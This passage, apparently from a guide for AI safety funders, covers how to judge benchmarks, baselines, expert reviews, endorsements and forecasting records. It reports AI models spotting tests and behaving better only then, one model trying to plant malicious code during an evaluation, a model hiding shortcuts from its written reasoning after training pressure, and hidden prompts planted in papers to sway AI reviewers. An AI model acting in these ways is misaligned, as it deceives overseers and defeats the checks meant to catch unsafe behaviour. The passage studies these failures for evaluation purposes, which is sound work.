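Pairs of capability tests correlated at 0.68 on average, so the first five benchmarks in the table follow general capability about as closely as a capability test does. Around half of the safety benchmarks in the study had this problem. A negative figure means that more capable models did worse. Flattery, for instance, increased with capability, so there was no reason to expect scale alone to fix it.

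A benchmark's description was a poor guide to which group it belonged in. Even two measures of the same property could have very different correlations with accuracy. The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, is often used to check whether a model's confidence is justified. Across models, it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it rewards correct answers as well as justified confidence. RMS calibration error, which measures only whether confidence is justified, had a correlation of 0.20.

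Ren and colleagues judge scalable oversight, the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, more harshly than their data support. They call many scalable oversight methods repackaged capability work because GPQA and QuALITY are in effect capability tests. But researchers studying AI debate, one of these methods, can use GPQA simply as a supply of hard questions and measure whether the same judge picks more right answers with a debate than without one. If the models are the same in both conditions, a stronger model does not explain the difference. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model constant can solve the problem, but they object that researchers have often dropped such rules once a benchmark became popular.

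The figures are also old, covering only models from 2024 and earlier, and a correlation can change when developers change how they train models. Ren and colleagues suspect this had already happened to ANLI, a reading test full of questions that older models had answered incorrectly. It may once have measured something distinct from capability, but by 2024 its correlation with capability was 0.82. With only 26 models, a correlation near zero could also easily be off by 0.2 through chance.

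A funder should therefore ask for the correlation to be recalculated on current models, which an engineer can do in a few days if the benchmark is public. If the correlation is high, the team should show a gain with the underlying model held constant. It should also explain why the problem needs a grant, since the next generation of models may score better anyway. Ren and colleagues also warn grantmakers that researchers have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when they apply for safety money.

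### Does it measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe intelligence or extraversion directly, so their results depend on whether the test measures them well. Alignment researchers have the same difficulty measuring honesty and harmlessness.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is a review by 29 experts of 445 language model benchmarks from six leading conferences. Almost all the benchmarks had some weakness. About 78% defined the property they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions. Only 53% of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended property. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

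The choice of questions matters as much as the definition. Around 38% of the benchmarks reused material written for other purposes, either earlier benchmarks or human exams. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school maths competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score is a poor guide to how it handles less convenient numbers.

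The exact percentages are uncertain because two reviewers read the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). Experts can disagree about whether a definition is contested, but the missing evidence in nearly half the papers is harder to attribute to differences in judgment.

A layperson can do part of this check by reading 20 randomly chosen questions from the benchmark and trying to imagine one model that has the property being tested but scores badly, and another that lacks it but scores well. The second is easy to imagine for ETHICS, which tests whether a model can recognise that an action is wrong, because a con artist would do well on it. TruthfulQA has a similar gap, because a model with the relevant knowledge can pass and still lie when it has something to gain. Both are among the benchmarks whose scores rose with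 capability, probably because they test knowledge, which increases with capability. Ren and colleagues also noticed this pattern but warned against trusting it without measuring.

If the team replies that the benchmark is standard in the field, the funder learns only that other people use it. A better answer is a result from outside the benchmark, such as evidence that models scoring well on an honesty test also mislead users less often in ordinary use.

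### Did the baseline get a fair chance?

Researchers measure a benchmark gain against a baseline, which is a simpler or older method. They can make any new method look good by choosing a weak baseline or by putting too little work into it. Most machine-learning methods have settings that need adjusting, and a team that spends three months adjusting its own method and an afternoon adjusting the old one will probably find an improvement, even if the two are equally good and nobody is cheating.

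Weak baselines can make a stagnant field appear to be improving. In *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), Timothy Armstrong and colleagues reviewed a decade of research on document search. Dozens of experiments had reported gains on the same standard collections of documents, and the gains were often statistically significant. But when they compared the scores by year, they found little evidence that search had improved. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the original competitions, so each team could beat its baseline without advancing the field.

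Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim found something similar in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). Metric learning trains a model to place similar images close together, and recent papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of methods a decade old. Some of them had paired the new method with a newer and stronger neural network. Others had used the test data to decide when to stop training. When Musgrave and colleagues gave old and new methods the same network and the same amount of tuning, the improvements were marginal at best. (Sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tool, also did badly against simple baselines.)

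More recently, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested a series of small language models that had been trained to reason and whose developers had reported gains on maths benchmarks. One popular benchmark, the 2024 AIME, has just 30 questions, so one extra right answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Language models also choose their words partly at random. When the researchers reran the same model and changed only the random numbers, its scores typically varied by 5 to 15 points. Changing the computer hardware could shift the result by up to 8 points.

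Open-RS is a set of three models made by further training a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15% on several benchmarks. Averaged over ten runs, the starting model scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME, and the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The largest gain was 2.6 points. Going by the spread between runs, chance would typically produce a difference of about 2.9 points in a ten-run average, so none of the three had a detectable advantage.

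Other gains were real. DeepScaleR, which began from the same starting model, scored 37.0%, a gain more than three times as large as chance would typically produce. Models trained on worked solutions from stronger models also kept their gains on both the 2024 and 2025 exams. Several models trained by reinforcement learning did noticeably worse relative to their starting models on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that their developers had fitted them to the older questions. Language models have become far better at mathematics since then, but many individual papers reported progress that had not occurred, even while the field as a whole was progressing quickly.

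These three cases come from outside alignment, but alignment researchers run the same kind of experiment, often on the same small models. Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of benchmark papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A funder can ask how many times the team ran each method, how much the scores varied, and who tuned the baseline and for how long. On a small benchmark, fewer than ten runs is a warning sign. If the funder is paying for a replication anyway, the replicators can tune the baseline themselves.

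### Does the model suspect a test?

An AI model can undermine a safety benchmark by recognising that it is being tested and behaving more safely only then, even if nobody programmed it to do so. Volkswagen's diesel cars produced misleading test results in a similar way. From 2009 the company sold cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, so the laboratory's instruments were accurate but their readings did not show how much the cars polluted on the road.

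The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave alignment tests to a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Anthropic tried to measure whether a model behaves differently because it suspects it is being tested, using interpretability tools to look for a link between the model's internal signs of suspicion and its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that this link appeared in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three other Claude models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, a reader cannot correct the test results for the effect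 of suspicion.

Bad behaviour in a test is still worth taking seriously. In July 2026 an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to plant malicious code in real people's software during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model's reasoning frequently included invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

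Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or greater awareness of being tested. A funder won't be able to settle this from the scores if two organisations with direct access to the models cannot.

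A pass is weaker evidence of safety when an unsafe model can recognise the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safe model passes 95% of the time and an unsafe model that doesn't recognise the test passes 30% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 30, or about 3.2, and raises a 50% estimate that the model is safe to 76%. If the unsafe model usually recognises the test and passes 90% of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.06 and a pass raises the estimate only to 51%. A failure would still lower it from 50% to 33%.

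Whether a model can tell it is being tested matters most for agendas that claim to make models behave better, because a training method might raise scores by teaching the model to spot tests rather than by improving its behaviour. If a team has never checked for this, its results show, at best, how the model behaves when it thinks someone is watching. The team should have tried to find out, for example by comparing behaviour in cases where the model suspects a test with cases where it doesn't, or by rebuilding the test from records of real use.

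### Has training against the measure hidden the problem?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers read it, or have another model read it, to catch misbehaviour. One common kind is taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Researchers may be tempted to count how often a model mentions shortcuts in its reasoning and train it until the count falls.

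Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. During training, the language of shortcuts in the reasoning became 61% less frequent. Anyone tracking only that number would have reported a success, even though features of the solutions that tend to accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled.

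In a comparable run where the penalty could not depend on the reasoning, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It was still one small run, and Google did not use the model in any product. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites it as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

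A team can also run into this problem without making Google's mistake. Some models can control what appears in their reasoning quite well, and their developers may not know it. Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at this, but the benchmark for it did not exist when Google released the model.

Funders can ask a team whether training rewarded the model for scoring better on this measure or a closely related one. Researchers who optimise one measure need a second that they don't optimise. If only the first improves, the model has probably learned to score well on it without improving at what it is meant to track. In Google's case, the evidence came from checking the solutions as well as the reasoning.

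### Should alignment have numbers that go up?

In 2025, two researchers argued about whether alignment researchers should avoid metrics altogether, given how many ways metrics can go wrong. Sam Marks of Anthropic wants at least one part of the field to have a number that everybody tries to raise. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks bad metrics are worse than none.

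In alignment auditing, an investigator examines a model for hidden aims and bad habits. Researchers can practise on models in which a colleague has planted a flaw. If the investigator is an AI agent, they can repeat the exercise many times, with and without a particular tool. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes that auditing researchers define their job as building tools that raise the agents' success rate. Marks argues that researchers in the field cannot currently tell which research directions are working, so they defer to a few thought leaders who disagree with one another.

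Ngo replied in the comments that "numbers-go-up science" is an oxymoron, because major advances change people's ideas of what is worth measuring, so nobody can choose the metric beforehand. Predicting which open problems in biology the theory of evolution would solve was about as hard as coming up with the theory. If physicists had spent the centuries after Galileo improving his measurements, good as some of them were, they would have missed most of what followed. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and a proxy designed before the field understood its subject would mislead them.

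Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none and denied having called for metrics in general. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether anyone in alignment can yet design a good metric and whether auditing success is one.

Auditing success does not depend on anybody's opinion, because whoever planted the flaw knows the right answer. Running the same agent with and without a tool holds capability constant and provides a baseline. The measure's weak point is construct validity, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arose by itself. Marks concedes that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence came from planted flaws, and suggests also testing agents on problems that users found in released models. When Marks wrote, only one high-quality test model existed for open-ended audits, and building it had taken 8 to 12 person-months. One commenter worried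 that today's models are bad at keeping secrets, so tools tested on them might fail on the models that matter most. Another thought that most methods would find a given flaw almost always or almost never, which would make small gains in the average uninteresting.

Marks is right about agendas that promise a tool. If a team says its method finds hidden flaws, a funder can reasonably make funding conditional on the method finding them more often than the next best method does. Marks is also more convincing than Ngo on deference. Ngo trusts great researchers to judge the quality of their own work. Perhaps they can, but a funder can't rely on their judgement without first deciding who the great researchers are.

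Ngo is right about agendas that aim to work out what to measure, such as agent foundations and some interpretability research. A funder who insists on a metric from such a team will get one, but it will probably be bad, because the team cannot yet know what a good one would look like. The lack of a benchmark is almost no evidence against such an agenda.

Marks mentions a test that suits these agendas better. A researcher who claims an insight should be able to demonstrate it by solving a problem that nobody else can solve, and may construct the problem after having the insight. A funder can let the team choose the problem, then pay someone outside the agenda to spend a few weeks trying to solve it with existing methods. If the outsider succeeds, the insight may still be correct, but the team hasn't yet shown that solving the problem required it.

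## Endorsements and expert review

A funder who cannot interpret an agenda's benchmarks, or is assessing an agenda that has none, will usually ask someone who knows the field. The answer may be a public endorsement, such as a signature on an open letter or a quotation on a website, or a private reference, given in a call or an email, often by someone the applicant suggested. The funder may instead arrange a structured review, choosing the reviewers, asking them all the same questions and recording each answer before they talk to each other. Open Philanthropy did something like this in 2016 when it reviewed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early agent foundations group.

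Public endorsements often don't address the research agenda itself. UK AISI quotes all seven expert advisers to the UK's Alignment Project on the programme's website. They call alignment an important problem and support the programme, and two favour approaches with provable guarantees, but none assesses a particular project.

Funders can be misled in the same way if they read another funder's grant as an endorsement of the research agenda, because the grant may have been made for other reasons. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, an alignment grantmaker explains that much of a grant's value is indirect. If $25,000 persuades somebody to work on alignment instead of making AI more capable, the effect on that person's career matters far more than the project.

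Private references can be more candid, but they leave no record and are hard to compare. Almost all the research on how well experts judge proposals is about structured review, mostly in medicine.

### How far reviewers agree

Outsiders cannot study the records of real grant reviews at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), so Elizabeth Pier, Molly Carnes and colleagues staged their own reviews, with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. They found no agreement between reviewers who had scored the same application, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Each reviewer consistently gave worse scores for more weaknesses, but reviewers differed widely in how much a given number of weaknesses lowered the score.

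Discussion made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels but −0.05 between panels. Each panel had reached a shared view unrelated to those of the other panels. A funder who hears that a panel was unanimous should therefore ask whether its members wrote down their scores before they met.

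The reviewers may have shown no agreement partly because all 25 applications were good enough to have won funding, and proposals of similar quality are hard to rank. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee illustrated this problem in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, using 72 applications to another biomedical programme. They calculated the reliability of a single review, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from who reviewed them. Across all 72 applications it was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When only the top fifth or less of the applications were included, an estimate of zero was quite likely. But including weaker proposals does not always make reviews reliable. In an experiment with 412 scientists and 48 NIH applications, half of which NIH had turned down, even the average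 of three reviews had a reliability of only 0.2.

Norwegian funders did somewhat better. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four of them and found that a single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging more reviews helps, and a standard formula predicts by how much. If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

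k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the correlation between individual reviewers' scores (r) is 0.25, the average score of three reviewers has a reliability of 0.5. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, takes nine reviewers. The four funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application but averaged between three and five.

Replacing unusually harsh or lenient reviewers would barely reduce disagreement, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they notice more points to dispute, or because they receive the most complex applications.

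Reviewers seem to be better at recognising weak proposals than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, which used a hypothetical funding cut-off, pairs of reviewers agreed 81% to 82% of the time on whether one of the poorer applications was fundable, but only 33% to 35% of the time on the top ones. Part of this gap arises because the cut-off was close to the top of the scale, so most possible scores fell below it. A funder can reasonably use a small panel to screen out poor proposals, but shouldn't put much weight on its ranking of the rest.

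### Do high scores predict good research?

Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, so it also matters how the projects they scored turned out. Two teams used the same NIH records and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. The earlier analysis covered 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008, and controlled for each applicant's publications, past grants and institution. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, so the reviewers had evidently noticed something that wasn't on the applicant's CV.

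Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analyzed only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in grant productivity. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

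Both results can be true. The earlier team included grants with scores that would not win funding today, and a relationship is easier to see over a wider range of scores. It also measured averages, and a 15% difference in average citations is much smaller than the variation between individual grants. The result from Fang and colleagues is the relevant one for a funder choosing between two proposals that both look good. Neither team could observe what the rejected projects would have produced, and both relied heavily on citations, which are a poor guide to whether a result will hold up.

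### Reviewers who are close to the topic

Reviewers from inside an agenda know more about it but may favour their own kind of work, so it is not obvious whether a funder should want them. The two effects show up differently in the scores. Favouritism alone will raise the scores of good and bad proposals alike, while expertise will raise the scores of good proposals and lower those of bad ones.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that NIH reviewers close to an applicant's work were both better informed and more biased about it. Li measured closeness by whether the reviewer had cited the applicant's work, according to an American Economic Association summary. The benefits of the reviewers' knowledge were at least as large as the harm from their bias, so Li warns that seeking out impartial reviewers may lead to worse choices.

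Evaluators can also score a proposal lower because it is close to their own research. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at an American medical school with 150 proposals and 142 evaluators. They randomly assigned about 15 proposals to each evaluator and hid the applicants' names. Evaluators whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower on a ten-point scale than those whose research was furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts see more of a proposal's flaws.

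The two studies measured closeness differently, so they may not conflict. The difference may also arise because NIH reviewers know whose work they are reading. If so, friendliness towards colleagues may outweigh experts' ability to spot flaws when names are visible, and a funder could use reviewers' expertise with less bias by hiding names where possible. In a small field, though, reviewers will often guess whose work it is.

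In the same competition, Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals did worse. The researchers could not rule out that those proposals really were worse. But according to *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so an agency that ranks proposals by average score will tend to reject them. A funder looking for new agendas could set aside some money for proposals that divide the reviewers, after reading the reasons on each side.

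### Five endorsements from one small field

Averaging works only if the opinions are independent, and endorsements in a small field rarely are. Suppose the weak signal from earlier, with its likelihood ratio of 1.4, is an endorsement from a respected researcher. A funder who starts at 40% and receives five independent endorsements should end at 78%. If four of the endorsers are repeating what the fifth told them, the funder has only one independent opinion and should end at 48%.

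| Separate opinions behind the five endorsements | Chance that the agenda is healthy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
| 2 | 57% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 4 | 72% |
| 5 | 78% |

This kind of repetition doesn't require dishonesty. Few people have time to check a difficult agenda, so most rely on someone they trust. Researchers who trained together, write papers together and read the same forum also tend to make the same mistakes, even if each has read the work.

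A second problem is that applicants choose their endorsers. Suppose 60 people know an agenda well enough to judge it, and 40% of them would approve of it if it were healthy, but only 15% if it were stagnant. The healthy agenda would have 24 possible endorsers and the stagnant one 9. An applicant could easily get five glowing letters for either, so the letters are worthless as evidence. If the funder instead picks one of the 60 at random and that person approves, the likelihood ratio is 40 to 15, or about 2.7, which raises the funder's estimate that the agenda is healthy from 40% to 64%. An anonymous survey of all 60 would be even better.

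### Ties of money, work and friendship

Some endorsers also have a stake in the answer. Much of the early funding for AI safety came from a small social circle. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed on its grant page that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky went to work there in 2025. Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. So did Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of the new money the field expects would come from Anthropic's founders and employees.

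Public programmes have such ties too. The Alignment Project's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. One of its advisers, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won one of the programme's grants. The advisers' published role is to guide the programme's direction, and a separate panel and board choose the grantees, so the grant is not evidence of favouritism. Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when it launched the programme, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He now leads Resolution, which Coefficient funds.

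Even the press that covers the field may depend on the field's funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* disclosed that Open Philanthropy was the newsletter's main funder.

Defenders of these arrangements can reply that the people who understand an agenda best will always have ties to it. Someone who has never worked with, been paid by or argued with alignment researchers probably knows little about alignment. Li's results support this reply, because if NIH had barred close reviewers, the loss of knowledge would have at least offset the reduction in bias. This is a reason to consult people with ties, but not to accept their praise uncritically.

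A close colleague's doubts about an agenda can be more informative than their praise. Suppose the colleague would praise 90% of healthy agendas and express doubts about the rest, but would also praise 80% of stagnant ones. If a funder initially puts the chance that the agenda is healthy at 40%, praise raises that estimate only to 43%, while doubts lower it to 25%. Praise from a competitor for the same grant is also valuable, because competitors seldom praise weak work.

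### How the Alignment Project chose its grantees

The first round of the Alignment Project is a recent example of a public body trying to use insiders' knowledge without letting them decide. In the first of two stages, applicants sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem and a list of their five most relevant earlier outputs. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team was likely to deliver. Experts called research sponsors judged these applications, and conflicts of interest were taken into account from this stage on.

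The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. A sponsor then helped each shortlisted team improve its plan and budget over several weeks. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 won funding. The sponsors could not sit on the final panel, a rule meant "to avoid advocacy bias" (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). The rule is sensible because anyone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will want it to succeed.

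The weak point is the first stage, which eliminated about seven in eight applicants before the independent panel saw anything. The published timetable allowed roughly a week between the deadline and the results. Reviewers are best at screening out weak proposals, but a week for 800 applications leaves them little time to consider an unfamiliar idea. Members of the funding coalition could also score applications by their own criteria, which could give a company influence over the research it pays for. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that OpenAI, which joined later, said its money would not affect how projects are chosen.

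A funder who copies this procedure should decide beforehand how many people will read each proposal, and publish how much those readers agreed. The procedure may not be tested again soon. AISI had announced another round for the summer of 2026, but according to a later notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, a similar programme is unlikely that year.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another of the backers, gives more power to one person, the programme director. According to ARIA's *Project review and selection process* (2024), outside experts who pass a conflict-of-interest check score the technical parts of a proposal, and the director then weighs the scores. This lets a director back a proposal that divided the experts, but it also lets a bad director keep backing such proposals.

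### Do AI safety funders neglect standard practice?

Private AI safety funders are less formal than these agencies, and people close to them have criticised them for it. *Doing EA Better* (2023), an anonymous critique, argues that effective altruism, the movement from which much of AI safety philanthropy grew, mistakes seniority and shared values for expertise and neglects impartial peer review.

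Some documented practices support this criticism. At Coefficient, a single person approves a typical grant. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI safety funder ARM Fund, says that one manager writes up each application and scores it from −5 to +5. The other managers can read the write-up before they give their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is high enough. These scores are not independent, so an average of four may reflect little more than the first manager's opinion.

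The evidence on peer review partly supports the informal funders. Panels are slow, three reviewers are too few to rank good proposals reliably, and averaging scores may penalise new ideas. A funder who replaced a well-informed grantmaker with a conventional panel might wait six months longer for decisions that were no better. The critics have a stronger case about the parts of standard practice that take almost no time, such as having reviewers write down their scores before seeing anyone else's, recording conflicts of interest, and keeping the scores to compare with later results. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, which collects separate valuations from several people, shows that private funders can do some of this.

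### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can review a proposal in minutes for a few dollars, and by some measures it does this about as well as a person. In November 2025 Yixing Jiang and Andrew Ng of Stanford released an AI reviewer for research papers and tested it on submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The correlation between its scores and a human reviewer's was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers. Human reviewers agree only weakly with each other, so matching their level of agreement is a low standard. The AI reviewer's scores were worse than a human reviewer's at predicting which papers the conference accepted, although the human scores had an unfair advantage because they helped decide acceptance.

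AI reviewers may be more useful for finding mistakes than for giving scores. Another large conference, AAAI-26, added an unscored AI review to each of 22,977 submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), by Joydeep Biswas and colleagues, reported that authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones for technical accuracy. Both trials used finished papers. A grant proposal describes work that hasn't been done yet, so reviewing one involves more guesswork.

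People can also manipulate AI reviewers. In July 2025, *Nikkei Asia* found 17 papers with hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI models to give positive reviews. A funder can find such instructions by reading the file's plain text. Convincing fabricated papers are harder to catch. *BadScientist* (2025), by Fengqing Jiang and colleagues, used an AI agent to write papers about experiments that never happened. AI reviewers often noted signs of fabrication but still gave the papers scores high enough for acceptance. Today's models are much stronger and probably catch more, but they also help applicants write more convincing proposals.

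Ten runs of the same model do not give ten independent opinions, just as five friends may not give five. Models from different companies are more independent, though they learn from much of the same text. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also have a conflict of interest, because they make the leading models, run their own alignment agendas and have a commercial interest in which safety methods people consider adequate. A model could absorb its maker's views in training without anyone intending it. To check for this, a funder can submit the same proposal to rival companies' models, then resubmit it with the company names swapped to see whether the verdict depends on the names rather than the research.

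The safest way to use an AI reviewer is to ask it for claims that a person can verify, such as an error in a proof, a missing comparison or an earlier paper reporting the same work. Its overall score should carry no more weight than one endorsement.

### Questions to put to an endorser

A funder can learn much more from an endorsement by spending half an hour on the phone with the person who gave it, asking questions that require no technical knowledge.

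- Which of the team's papers have you read closely, and whose opinion do you rely on for the rest? If several endorsers name the same person, the funder should count them as one opinion and call that person.
- What do you do differently in your own work because of this agenda? An insider who admires a result but has never used it is giving weaker evidence.
- Have you worked with, lived with, paid or been paid by anyone on the team, and do you own shares in a company that would benefit?
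- How many agendas have people asked you to endorse in the past two years, and how many did you turn down? Praise from somebody who never refuses has a likelihood ratio of 1.
- If this grant had to come out of another agenda's budget, which one would you cut? Most people will call a friend's project promising, but fewer will name something worse.
- What would the team have to find, or fail to find, in the next year for you to change your mind?
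- Who is the best-informed person who thinks this agenda is a mistake, and what is their argument? The funder should then ring that person and check whether the endorser described the argument fairly.

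## Forecasting track records

A funder who has phoned an endorser and then the best-informed critic may end up with two credible people who contradict each other. Goldman thought track records might be the best way to choose between them. In AI safety, though, people use "forecasting record" for three different things:

- forecasts of AI progress, such as when a model will reach a given benchmark score
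- forecasts of the results of planned experiments, such as whether a training method will make a model lie less
- a team's forecasts of its own milestones, such as when it will release a tool

An adviser with a good record of forecasting AI progress may never have predicted the result of an experiment, even though such predictions are better evidence of whether someone understands a research agenda.

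### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and somebody who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Forecasters are calibrated if the events they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

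Suppose a team runs ten experiments and five of them succeed. Three invented forecasters predicted the results.

| | Experiments 1–5 (four succeeded) | Experiments 6–10 (one succeeded) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% each | 50% each | 0.25 |
| Ben | 80% each | 20% each | 0.16 |
| Cara | 100% each | 0% each | 0.20 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which experiments to run. Ben is both calibrated and informative. Cara sorts the experiments exactly as Ben does, but her score is worse because she is overconfident. The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty, since a forecaster who believes 60% can expect to score 0.24 by saying 60% and 0.36 by saying 95%.

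Easy questions can make any forecaster look good. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model on a particular dataset would make it noticeably more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned. This happened in only about 22% of their test cases, so someone who knew nothing about AI could be right about 78% of the time by always answering "no". Someone who always gave a probability of 22% would get a Brier score of about 0.17, nearly as good as Ben's. The problem is worse for rarer events. If 5% of the events happen, a forecaster who always says 5% gets a Brier score below 0.05. A funder should therefore compare any forecaster with a simple rule, such as "nothing will change", on the same questions.

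### How little a short record proves

Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, and one is really better by 0.03 in Brier score, a third of Ben's lead over Ana. The gap between their scores varies from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, they need

((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 / 0.03)² = 14² = 196

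shared questions. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With only ten questions, the same calculation gives a smallest detectable gap of about 0.13, so ten experiments are too few to show that Ben is better than Ana.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Questions about AI progress seldom are, because a better training method raises scores on dozens of benchmarks at once. A forecaster who made one lucky guess about the overall pace of progress can therefore be right on 50 questions.

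### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability to the progress that occurred on four AI benchmarks, and experts gave it 24.6%. But both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture about 30 times as much in 2024 as the machines actually did.

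Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed no change or a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to show that the group could beat the trend rule.

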